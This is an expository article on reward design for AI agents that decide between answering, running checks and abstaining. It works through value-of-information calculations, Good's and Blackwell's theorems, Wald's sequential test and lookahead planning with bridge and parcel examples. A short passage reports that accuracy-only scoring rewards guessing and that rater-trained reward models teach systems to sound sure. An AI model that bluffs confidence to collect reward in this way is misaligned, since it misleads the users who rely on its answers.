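# Reward design for AI systems that can request further checks before answering

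## The choice between answering, checking and abstaining

Reward design means deciding which behaviours earn an AI system high or low scores during training. Language models now often work as agents, programs that can search the web, run code, query a database or ask a person a question before replying. An agent usually has a draft answer early on, and it can give the draft, withhold it or gather more information about it first. An agent that seldom checks its drafts passes errors on to its users, while one that checks everything runs up fees, keeps people waiting and asks them questions that don't affect the outcome. The designer wants a reward that trains the system to run the checks whose benefits outweigh these drawbacks and skip the rest.

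### Drafts, beliefs and prices

A check is any action that brings in information before the final answer, such as a search, a test, a tool call or a question to a person. Checks differ in reliability and in the resources they use. The menu is the set of checks available to the system at a given moment. The system's belief is the probability it assigns to its draft being right.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) formalizes this setting. The system receives a query whose answer depends on a hidden fact, about which it has a prior belief. At each step it either explores, which returns an observation it can use to update that belief, or gives a final answer, which ends the episode. In one of the paper's tasks, the system has to load a data file without knowing the column separator, the quote character or whether there is a header row to skip. It can test one of these features,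 run code based on its best guess and read any error message, or give its answer.

The cost of a check depends on who bears it. Ding and colleagues list API fees, delay and the burden on the user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study when an agent should ask its user a question, and they define the cost as the time and effort the user spends on the dialogue. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let users set the costs themselves, including those of reading a question, typing a reply and receiving a wrong action. Dollars, seconds and annoyance have no common unit, so the designer has to supply one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scores Are Not Decisions* with a single number that converts tool cost into units of task success. Similarly, the price of a check is the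 amount the reward deducts for running it, measured in the same units as the reward for answers.

Some reward designs subtract a penalty for checks. Ding and colleagues instead multiply the reward for a correct final answer by a factor below one for each exploration step. Under their scheme, checks don't reduce the reward for a wrong answer, because that reward is already zero. A subtracted penalty lowers the reward whether the system answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains.

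Most research has studied only two of the three kinds of action at a time. One line of work compares answering with abstaining (ending without an answer) and leaves out further checks. For example, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, sets aside planning and tool use to isolate the decision to act or defer. The other line, which includes the work of Ding, Dong, Nguyen-Hien and their co-authors, compares checking with committing and gives abstention no payoff of its own. *RealControlBench* (2026), a set of tests for controlling language models and agents, includes all three options. Of its 3,109 tool-use cases, 1,226 call for using a tool, 873 for asking the user about a missing detail and 1,010 for abstaining because no suitable tool exists. But the right choice in these cases depends on what the request and the tool list contain,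 not on penalties and probabilities.

The decision to check and the decision to abstain cannot be fully separated. A system that doubts its draft may abstain only because the available check requires too many resources. A check that can expose a bad draft is of little use if the system must answer anyway and has no better answer to give.

### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for problems in which a system makes a series of decisions and receives scores for them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, sets out the standard account, in which an agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state. The policy is the system's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. The reward is a number attached to an action in a given situation. An episode is one complete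 run, which here ends when the system answers or abstains. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the average over all the ways an episode might go, weighted by their probability.

A problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent acts on its belief about the hidden state, which it revises as observations arrive. Finding the exact best policy is infeasible in general but easy in small cases, which is one reason to work through a small case first.

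A language model is itself the policy, and it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. Training samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics or coding, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes binary correctness as the natural reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the typical values as 1 for a right answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. Such a reward depends only on the final answer, so two episodes that reach the same answer score the same, even if one used a single search and the other used forty.

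This procedure does not require a system to weigh costs and benefits explicitly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports an experiment in which three models answered hard science questions, with the payoffs for right, wrong and refused answers stated in the prompt. Of the 100 responses examined, only 4 contained an expected-value calculation, all of them correct. When the science questions were replaced with a simple gamble on four boxes, 95 of 100 responses contained one. The models date from 2024, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but the gap suggests that models may not habitually do a calculation they are able to do. More deliberation may not close the gap either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found in 2026 that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

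One remedy, used by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, is to leave the model unchanged and add a procedure that estimates, at the moment of use, whether a question is worth asking. The other is to train the behaviour into the policy, which is where reward design applies. Ding and colleagues combined the two by giving the model an estimate of its own uncertainty and then training it with reinforcement learning, which worked better than the training alone.

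### The reward and the user's interest

A training reward is a proxy for how well the outcome serves the person who asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a score as an approximation of a response's usefulness and point out that usefulness depends on context. Inventing an expansion for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. Overstating a lift's limit is also worse than making a small error in an answer that a student might still find useful. Developers give little guidance on these differences. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much.

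The reward can differ from the user's interest in several ways. It may assign the wrong values to outcomes or omit an outcome. An earlier preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. Guessing is a sensible strategy in that exam, but people would not want a colleague to do it at work. The reward may also measure the wrong thing. Many systems learn from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses human raters will prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns this preference, and the system trained on it learns to sound sure.

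Penalties for checking can be wrong in the same way. If the reward deducts a large amount for a search that barely inconveniences the user, training will produce a system that guesses when it could have searched. If the reward deducts nothing for questions to the user, training won't discourage the system from asking more than the user has patience for.

### An example: who designed the bridge?

Suppose a user asks who designed a certain bridge, and the system has drafted an answer naming one of a great many possible people. One check is available, which returns "right" or "wrong" for the draft. In practice, this could be a search for the bridge and the name together. Finding pages that connect the two supports the draft. Finding none counts against it, but does not show who else might have designed the bridge.

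| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the draft is right, before any check | 0.7 |
| Probability that the verdict is correct | 0.9 |
| Payoff for a right answer | 1 |
| Payoff for a wrong answer | −2 |
| Payoff for abstaining | 0 |
| Price of the check | 0.1 |

These figures assume that the verdict is correct nine times in ten whether the draft is right or wrong, so the check is equally good at confirming good drafts and catching bad ones. They also assume that the system loses 0.1 for each check, whatever the verdict, and that the payoffs and this deduction reflect what the outcomes are worth to the user. The best policy under these figures is therefore the one the user would want. A training reward may use the same values or different ones.

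Because the question is open, with hundreds of possible engineers, a system whose draft is rejected has no good second guess. Its practical options are to give the draft anyway or to abstain. If there were only two candidates, it could switch to the other one.

The wrong-answer penalty, *w*, is the amount deducted for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Here *w* is 2, which is harsher than the 0 or 1 that *F-GRPO* reports as typical in training but milder than some of the examples in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, which also sets refusal at 0. That paper pairs a reward of 1 with a penalty of 4 for releasing new code and 8 for a decision on surgery, while brainstorming gets a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1. It argues that people should set these values because they depend on the task and on who has a stake in it. The reward for success can also reflect the stakes.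 Dong and colleagues give 1 for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis.

The figure of 0.7 is the most generous of these assumptions. It means that across many drafts to which the system assigns 0.7, seven in ten are right, but a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy in this way. Ding and colleagues asked a model how sure it was of its answers to factual questions and measured the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.029 after a statistical correction fitted on separate questions. Such a correction can therefore produce a usable probability, at least on questions like those used to fit it, but designers should not expect the model to provide one without correction.

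### Affordable checks and worthwhile checks

A check is feasible if it is available and fits the system's remaining budget of time, money or tool calls. It is worthwhile if deciding after seeing its result, instead of deciding now, would raise the expected payoff by more than the value of the resources it uses. The bridge check is feasible by assumption. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the figures in the table.

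Many checks are not worthwhile even when the system is able to make them. In the model of Feng and colleagues, each task needs a certain set of tools, and any tool beyond that set adds overhead without helping. They trained a rule that sets, before the agent starts work, how many tools it gets from the top of a ranked list. In simulated customer service for a retailer, the rule cut the number of information-reading tools given to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success on the tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that planned household tasks around a user's preferences. The version that weighed the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it satisfied those preferences around 6% better than a version that always asked. In a question-answering task where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the same method often found no benefit in asking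 first.

Conversely, another search might easily be worthwhile after the system has used its last permitted tool call. The budget is then too small, and penalizing the system will not fix that.

An outsider can more easily establish which checks a system could have run than whether any of them was worthwhile. A log of the episode usually shows which tools the system had and how much budget remained, and so which checks it could still have run. To judge whether one of them was worthwhile, a grader needs to know what the system believed at that moment and how reliable the check was, and an ordinary log contains neither. Hindsight is a poor substitute for this information because a draft that is very probably right will sometimes be wrong, so an error that one more search would have caught does not prove that the search was worth running at the time.

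A reward rule can penalize a system for omitting a check, which means answering or abstaining without running a check that its budget allowed. Much of the disagreement over these penalties is about whether they should apply whenever the budget allowed the check, or only when the check was also worthwhile.

### The designer's decisions

Before setting any reward, the designer needs to know what a single check is worth, which check the system should run when there are several, and when it should stop. Making the decisions about the reward in the right order then saves rework. For example, the penalty for a wrong answer already gives the system some reason to check, so a designer who set a bonus for checking first would have to revisit it.

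1. What a right, a wrong and a withheld answer each earn.
2. Whether to score the confidence that the system states along with its answer, and by what formula.
3. What to charge for the checks that the system runs, and whether to give credit for any of them.
4. What to do, if anything, about affordable checks that the system did not run.
5. How to test the trained system, and how to find the ways in which it collects reward without serving the user.

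## Calculating what one check is worth

The value of a check is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing its result, minus the expected payoff of deciding now. This value excludes the check's price, so a designer can calculate it first and then compare the two. Statisticians call it the expected value of sample information, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer wrote the standard treatment in a 1961 book.

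The calculation goes through every result that the check could return. For each one, it finds what the system would believe, which action would then be best, and what that action would earn on average. It weights these earnings by the probability of each result, adds them up, and subtracts what the best action would earn now:

value of a check = Σ P(*r*) × max E(payoff of *a*, given *r*) − max E(payoff of *a*)

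Here *r* is a result, *a* is an action such as giving the draft or abstaining, E is the expected value, and "max" means choosing the best action. In the first term, the system chooses an action after seeing the result, while in the second it chooses one action without knowing the result.

The expected value of perfect information is the value of an imaginary check that always reveals the truth. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard illustrated the idea by asking what a firm bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. No real check can be worth more than a perfect one, so a designer can rule out any check whose price exceeds that value without knowing how reliable the check is.

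### The bridge example, step by step

In the bridge example, giving the draft immediately earns 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.10. Abstaining earns 0, so the best option without the check is to give the draft.

The verdict is correct nine times in ten, so the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Draft is right | Draft is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
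| Verdict "right" | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Verdict "wrong" | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Bayes' rule gives the updated probability that the draft is right after each verdict. It divides the probability that the draft is right and the verdict occurs by the total probability of the verdict. After "right", the updated probability rises to 0.63 / 0.66 = 0.955. After "wrong", it falls to 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.206.

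At a belief of 0.955, giving the draft earns 0.864 on average, so the system should give it. At 0.206, giving the draft would earn −1.382 on average, so the system should abstain, which earns 0. Deciding after the check is therefore worth 0.66 × 0.864 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.57. Deciding now is worth 0.10, so the check is worth 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47.

Over 100 such questions, the check leads the system to withhold 34 drafts that it would otherwise have given. Withholding the 27 wrong drafts saves 54 points, and withholding the 7 right ones gives up 7. The net saving is 47 points, or 0.47 per question. The 66 confirmations add nothing, because the system would have given those drafts anyway.

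With perfect information, the system would give the 70 right drafts and withhold the 30 wrong ones. That earns 0.70 per question, so perfect information is worth 0.60. The real check is worth 0.13 less because it rejects 7 right drafts, at a loss of 1 each, and confirms 3 wrong ones, at a loss of 2 each.

The check adds 0.47 to the average reward per question, and running it deducts 0.10, so the net gain is 0.37. A system that runs the check earns 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47 per question. This equals the 0.47 that the check adds only because the deduction happens to match the 0.10 the system would earn by answering now.

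### Checks that cannot change the decision

Running a check does not make the draft any more likely to be right. If the system runs the bridge check but submits its draft regardless of the verdict, it earns an average of 0.864 in 66% of cases and −1.382 in the other 34%. Its overall average is 0.10, the same as without checking. Its estimated probability that the draft is right also stays the same on average. That estimate is 0.955 after one verdict and 0.206 after the other, which average to the original 0.70 when weighted by how often each verdict occurs.

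A check, however accurate, has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the system does. Before the result arrives, the possible good news and bad news balance out, so the expected payoff of any fixed action stays the same.

With the payoffs in the example, giving the draft beats abstaining when the belief is above two thirds. This threshold moves with the wrong-answer penalty, as a later section explains. A much weaker check might give the correct verdict 52% of the time. A "right" verdict would then raise the belief from 0.70 to 0.717, and a "wrong" verdict would lower it to 0.683. Both are above two thirds, so the system would give its draft either way and the check is worth nothing.

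A check is worth nothing until its verdict is correct about 54% of the time. Above that, its value rises by 0.013 for each percentage point of accuracy, and it exceeds the 0.1 penalty for requesting the check when accuracy reaches about 62%.

A check's value depends just as much on the system's prior belief that its draft is correct. For the check that is correct nine times in ten, the value peaks at 0.53 when the belief is two thirds, where giving the draft and abstaining have equal expected reward. At a belief of 0.9 the value is 0.09, slightly less than the penalty for requesting the check. At 0.95 it is zero, because even a "wrong" verdict would leave the belief at 0.68, still above two thirds. It is also zero below about 0.18, because even a "right" verdict would not raise the belief enough to justify answering.

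An overconfident system can therefore undervalue a check. If its drafts are right 70% of the time but it gives them a 95% chance of being right, it will calculate that the bridge check is worth nothing and skip it, even though the check is worth 0.47.

### Information gain

Another way to rate a check is by how much uncertainty it removes. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the design of experiments. Lindley intended the measure for cases where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

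The measure uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), measured in bits. It is 1 at a probability of 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, and 0 when the answer is certain. Information gain is the entropy before the check minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the probability of each result. In the bridge example, the entropy starts at 0.881 bits. It falls to 0.267 after "right" and 0.734 after "wrong", a weighted average of 0.425, so the information gain is 0.456 bits.

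Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by their expected benefit under current beliefs. It usually measures that benefit as information gain, though other measures exist. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observed that statisticians usually choose an experiment by maximizing some measure of information, leaving costs aside, but do not all agree on what counts as such a measure.

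Neither information gain nor the value of a check can be negative. Information gain is above zero whenever the result is statistically related to the truth, even if no result would change the decision and the check therefore has no value. For example, the check that is correct 52% of the time has an information gain of about 0.001 bits and a value of zero.

That gain is tiny, but the two measures can also rank reasonably informative checks in opposite orders. Suppose the system could also search an archive of signed drawings. The archive holds proof for one in ten right drafts and never appears to support a wrong one. If the search finds proof, the system knows its draft is right. If it finds nothing, the system's belief that the draft is right falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and it still gives the draft. The table compares this search with checks of different accuracy.

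| Check | Information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 52% of the time | 0.001 | 0 |
| Correct 60% of the time | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| Archive search | 0.038 | 0 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 0.456 | 0.47 |
| Always correct | 0.881 | 0.60 |

The archive search removes more uncertainty than the check that is correct 60% of the time, but it has no value here because it can only make the system surer of a draft it was going to give anyway. The weaker check has value because it sometimes raises enough doubt to stop the system from giving the draft.

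Information gain can be calculated without payoffs, so it is useful when nobody knows yet what the information is for, or when it will be used in many later decisions. But when a system is about to answer one question and the designer has already set the payoffs, rewarding information gain would encourage it to run checks like the archive search, which make it more certain without improving what it does.

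### When one check is better for every purpose

The value of a check depends on the payoffs, but some checks are better than others whatever the payoffs are. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is true. One check is more informative than another, in his sense, if adding random noise to the first check's results could reproduce the second's. For example, taking a verdict that is correct 90% of the time and reversing it at random in 47.5% of cases produces a verdict that is correct 52% of the time.

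Blackwell proved that the more informative of two checks is worth at least as much as the other to anyone who maximizes expected payoff, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one check is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) lists active learning, in which a training procedure picks which examples people should label, as one of the theorem's applications.

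Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the ordering by the plans that a check makes possible. A weather forecast that is always right lets a person carry an umbrella on exactly the days it rains. A forecast that is right 70% of the time does not, even though the person has the same choices after each forecast. Likewise, a perfect check would let the system give its draft exactly when the draft is right. With the real check, the closest it can come is to give nine in ten of its right drafts and one in ten of its wrong ones.

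This ordering does not rank many pairs of checks, including the archive search and the bridge check. With the payoffs in the example, the bridge check is worth 0.47 and the archive search is worth nothing. If a wrong answer lost 20 points instead of 2, the system would abstain by default and give its draft only when almost certain. The archive search would then be worth 0.07, because it occasionally provides proof, and the bridge check only 0.03. The archive search would be the better choice if both checks reduced the reward equally, even though its information gain is about a twelfth of the bridge check's. When Blackwell's ordering does not rank two checks, the designer therefore has to use the payoffs to choose between them.

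### Good's theorem

None of the values so far has been negative. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, under standard assumptions, a free check never lowers the expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a version of the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched another version in a note published posthumously in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

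The proof compares deciding now with checking first. A system that decides now must pick one action, while a system that checks first can pick a different action for each result. It can also ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, which earns the same on average as deciding now, as the bridge example showed. Picking the best action for each result does at least as well as ignoring it in every case, and so at least as well overall. In mathematical terms, a sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

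Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state will raise its citizens' total income at least as much as one that picks a single regime from the same options for the whole country.

Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge* that a check has zero value if its result is already certain or if the same action would be best whatever the result. Otherwise, the check has positive value.

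The theorem is about averages, so a check can still do harm in a particular case. For example, the bridge check leads the system to withhold a correct draft in 7 cases out of 100.

The theorem also doesn't require the system to learn anything for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that only shifts probabilities, which is closer to what happens when a language model reads several web pages and becomes somewhat more confident. Skyrms relaxes the conditions further. On his account, the system must regard the coming change of belief as genuine learning, so that its present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have.

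### When free evidence can do harm

Good's proof makes several assumptions, the first of which is that the check doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it's dry. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if it tested a script by running it, and so changed a database that the script was supposed to update later.

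The calculation also assumes that the system will interpret the result correctly and act on it sensibly, which is a serious limitation for language models. Suppose a system treats the verdict that is correct 52% of the time as though it were correct 90% of the time, and abstains whenever the verdict is "wrong". Its expected payoff falls from 0.10 without the check to 0.076 with it, even if nothing is deducted for the check.

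Other exceptions arise for people who do not maximize expected payoff in the ordinary way. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that declining further evidence can be rational when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely benefit. Her theory of risk-weighted utility allows a cautious person to weight uncertain gains by less than their probability. For example, someone who squares the probabilities treats a one-in-two chance of a gain as though it were one in four.

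Ye gives an example with two lotteries and three possible states of the world:

| State | Probability | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

With squared probabilities, the first lottery scores 0.28 and the second 0.14, so the cautious person prefers the first. A free test can reveal whether the state is C. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it is not, the second lottery scores 1.22 and the first 1.11, so the person switches to the second. Taking the test therefore means ending up with the second lottery's payoffs, which the person ranks lower before the test, so they would rather not take it.

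People who are cautious in this way sometimes still seek evidence. With the same squared probabilities, answering the bridge question at once would score −0.53, abstaining would score 0, and running the check for free before deciding would score 0.28.

Imprecise beliefs can also break the theorem. Some theories allow a belief to be a range of probabilities, and Ye cites a 2008 paper by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld among those showing that free evidence can lose its value under such theories. In the bridge example, suppose the system still gives its draft a 0.7 probability of being correct, but knows only that the check's accuracy is between 10% and 90%. After either verdict, the draft's probability of being correct could be anything from 0.206 to 0.955. If the system judges each action by the worst case in that range, it will abstain whatever the verdict and earn 0,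 whereas it would have earned 0.10 by skipping the check. A system that used a single estimate of the check's accuracy would not have this problem, because it could never expect a free check to leave it worse off.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which someone glances at a clock with 60 unmarked positions and can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of these are even. So whenever the hand is at an odd position, the glance is evidence that it is at an even one, and vice versa. Someone who looked before betting on odd or even would pick the losing bet every time. The example works only if people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which is disputed.

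Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from these cases. Wheeler reports the traditional Bayesian reply that the supposed exceptions involve a hidden disadvantage of learning, and that once it is counted the problem is an ordinary trade-off. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even when judged by the accuracy of one's beliefs. Ye proposes a middle way, in which more evidence does no harm to someone who is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. In the lottery example, the person could take the test and still choose the first lottery.

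For reward design, the exceptions about risk matter less than the one about misreading results. Standard reinforcement learning selects a whole policy by its average reward, so it evaluates plans in advance and does not use risk-weighting. But it does not guarantee that the trained system will interpret a search result correctly. The formula gives only the reward an ideal reasoner would get, so to find out whether a check helps a particular system, a designer needs to measure the reward that system gets after running the check.

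### What changes when the check has a price

Good's theorem covers only free checks. According to Ahmed and Salow, a check is free only if it takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities.

The theorem guarantees that a check's value is at least zero before deducting the penalty for running it, but not that the value exceeds the penalty. At a penalty of 0.1, running the check that is correct 52% of the time reduces the expected payoff from 0.10 to zero. Even the good check is slightly wasteful when the belief is already 0.9, because it is worth only 0.09. The theorem therefore does not support a rule that a system should run every check its budget allows.

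Blackwell's ordering is also no longer enough to determine which check to choose. A perfect check is worth 0.13 more than the bridge check, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for requesting it is less than 0.13 higher.

If the reward includes no penalty for checks, training does not discourage needless ones, because by the theorem an extra check never lowers the expected reward of a system that interprets results correctly.

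## Choosing among several checks and deciding when to stop

The bridge check's value of 0.47 assumes that the system must answer or abstain right after seeing the verdict. Agents usually have several checks available and can run them one after another. Part of a check's value then comes from the later checks that its result makes worthwhile, so the system has to decide which check to run next and when to stop.

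### The best plan under a budget

Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves such problems by working backwards from the point where the budget has run out. Let S(*b*) be the average payoff of stopping at belief *b* and taking the better of answering and abstaining. Let V(*b*, *B*) be the average payoff of the best plan from belief *b* with budget *B* left. Then:

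V(*b*, *B*) = max { S(*b*), max over affordable *q* of [ −price of *q* + Σ P(*r*) × V(*b* after *r*, *B* − budget used by *q*) ] }

Here *q* is a check and *r* is one of its possible results. The system can stop and collect S(*b*), or it can run a check, update its belief and face the same choice again with less budget. When the remaining budget is too small for any check, only S(*b*) remains, so the calculation starts there. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form for agents that rely on stored memories, with losses in place of payoffs.

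Suppose the system in the bridge example can consult several sources. Each consultation deducts 0.1 from the payoff, and each source gives the correct verdict nine times in ten and errs independently of the others. A "right" verdict multiplies the odds that the draft is right by nine, and a "wrong" verdict divides them by nine, so one verdict of each kind returns the belief to 0.70. The table gives the average payoff of the best plan from each belief, after deductions for any further checks.

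| Belief that the draft is right | No checks left | One left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 0.206 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

When the starting belief is 0.70, allowing two checks is worth no more than allowing one. After a first "wrong" verdict, a second check can at best return the belief to 0.70, where giving the draft has an expected reward of only 0.10. That happens about a quarter of the time, so the second check adds 0.026 on average, which is less than its penalty of 0.1.

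The second check becomes worthwhile when a third is available. If the second returns "right", the system can run the third from a belief of 0.70, which raises the average payoff from 0.10 to 0.47. Under the best plan with a budget of three, the system therefore gives the draft if the first verdict is "right" and checks again if it is "wrong". It abstains if the second verdict is also "wrong" and runs the third check if the second is "right". The larger budget raises the expected payoff by only 0.008, because the system needs the extra checks in only about a third of cases.

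The assumption that errors are independent is strong. If a second website copied its list of engineers from the first, it will repeat the first site's mistakes, so consulting it adds no information.

### Wald's sequential test

With no limit on the number of checks, the system's best plan in the bridge example is to give its draft once "right" verdicts lead by one, abstain once "wrong" verdicts lead by two, and otherwise check again. This rule is an instance of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

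Wald's test decides between two hypotheses, here that the draft is right and that it is wrong. After each observation, it divides the probability of the evidence so far under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. It accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts the second if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. In the bridge example, the limits are 9 and 1/81.

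The limits determine how often the test makes each kind of error. If α is the chance of giving a wrong draft and β is the chance of withholding a right one, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower limit β/(1 − α). Under the bridge rule, the system gives 98.9% of right drafts and 11.0% of wrong ones, compared with 90% and 10% with a single check. The extra checks mainly recover right drafts that the first verdict rejected. On average, the system runs 1.47 checks per question and earns a reward of 0.479 after deductions for those checks.

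In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The result assumes that observations are independent, of the same kind and unlimited in supply. The limits can stay fixed because the supply never runs out. As a limited supply of checks runs out, the system should stop at some beliefs where it would earlier have continued. In the table, this happens at 0.206 when only one check is left.

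### Weitzman's boxes

The system can use Wald's test to decide when to stop repeating one kind of check. In a 1979 paper on what he called Pandora's problem, the economist Martin Weitzman studied the order in which to try different options. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a fee to open it and a prize of unknown value. The searcher knows how likely each possible value is for each box, and can open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best prize found.

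Weitzman's solution gives each box a score, called its reservation value, that doesn't depend on the other boxes. If the searcher already held a prize of this value, opening the box would only just be worth the fee. The reservation value is the number *z* for which the fee equals the average amount by which the box's prize exceeds *z*, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as the reservation value of every unopened box.

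For example, suppose a coding agent has two repairs for a bug and can submit only a repair it has tested, and each test deducts 0.1 from its reward. The first repair has a 20% chance of fixing everything, which is worth 1, and is otherwise worthless. The second is sure to be a partial fix worth 0.55. On its own, the first repair earns 0.10 on average after the deduction, and the second earns 0.45. But their reservation values are 0.50 and 0.45, so the agent should test the risky repair first. That plan earns 0.46 on average, because the agent can still test and submit the partial fix if the first repair fails.

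This rule applies only when the prizes are independent and the searcher must open a box before taking it. The bridge problem meets neither condition, because every source gives evidence about the same draft and the system can return the draft without checking it.

Ding and colleagues tested language models on a variant in which exactly one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The model can name a box at any time or first verify one, and each verification multiplies the eventual reward by a factor γ, a kind of discount that a later section covers. They describe the best policy as naming a box once its probability exceeds γ and otherwise verifying the most probable one. The first part is correct, because verifying first yields at most γ, but when no box's probability exceeds γ, verifying is not always best. For example, with three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, naming one immediately yields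 0.333 on average, while verifying one first yields 0.267.

### Thinking as an action with a price

A system can also reason for longer about its draft without consulting anything outside itself. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as the same kind of decision in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They described a step of computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final action, minus the loss caused by the delay. An agent should therefore stop thinking when further thought is unlikely to change its choice enough to matter. They applied the idea to programs that search through possible moves in games such as Othello.

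Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. An agent that worked out the best plan for its own thinking might spend more time planning than the plan saved. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed approximations, including one that values each step of computation as though the agent would act immediately after it.

Looking further ahead when choosing checks takes much more computation. According to Wang and colleagues, with *m* checks that each have up to *k* possible results, looking one check ahead takes a number of evaluations proportional to *mk*, and looking two ahead can take one proportional to *m*²*k*². With five checks and two results each, *mk* is 10 and *m*²*k*² is 100. An exact plan has to cover every sequence of checks and results, so they used exact plans only as a standard for evaluating their system.

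### Where one-step calculation fails

One-step lookahead values each check as if the system had to stop after it. The system runs the check with the largest net value, updates its belief and repeats, stopping when no check has a positive net value. This works badly when two checks are useful only together.

Suppose an agent is about to send a parcel using a stored address and a stored item number. Each has an independent 0.6 chance of still being correct, and a perfect check of either one reduces the reward by 0.1. As in the bridge example, sending the parcel earns 1 if both details are correct and −2 otherwise, so the agent should send it only if the chance that both are correct is above two thirds. That chance is 0.36 at first, and confirming one detail raises it only to 0.6, so the agent would still abstain. Either check alone therefore has no value, and an agent using one-step lookahead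 would request neither.

The best plan is to check one detail and, if it is correct, check the other. The agent sends the parcel in 36% of cases. Checks reduce its reward by 0.16 on average, because it skips the second check when the first detail is wrong. The plan's average reward is 0.20, compared with 0 for abstaining at once.

Two-step lookahead finds this plan because it values the first check assuming the system may run one more. It would still miss a plan that needs three checks. If the parcel also depended on a third detail with the same chance and the same penalty for checking, checking all three in turn would earn 0.02, but no two checks would justify sending it.

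One-step methods do better when checks have diminishing returns, meaning that each check adds less the more the system already knows. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause formalized this condition in 2011 as adaptive submodularity. They proved that when it holds and no check makes the system worse off on average, always picking the check that adds the most achieves at least 63% of what the best plan could with the same number of checks. The parcel example violates the condition because the second check is worth nothing before the first check and 0.6 after a good result from it.

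### Greedy and exact question asking

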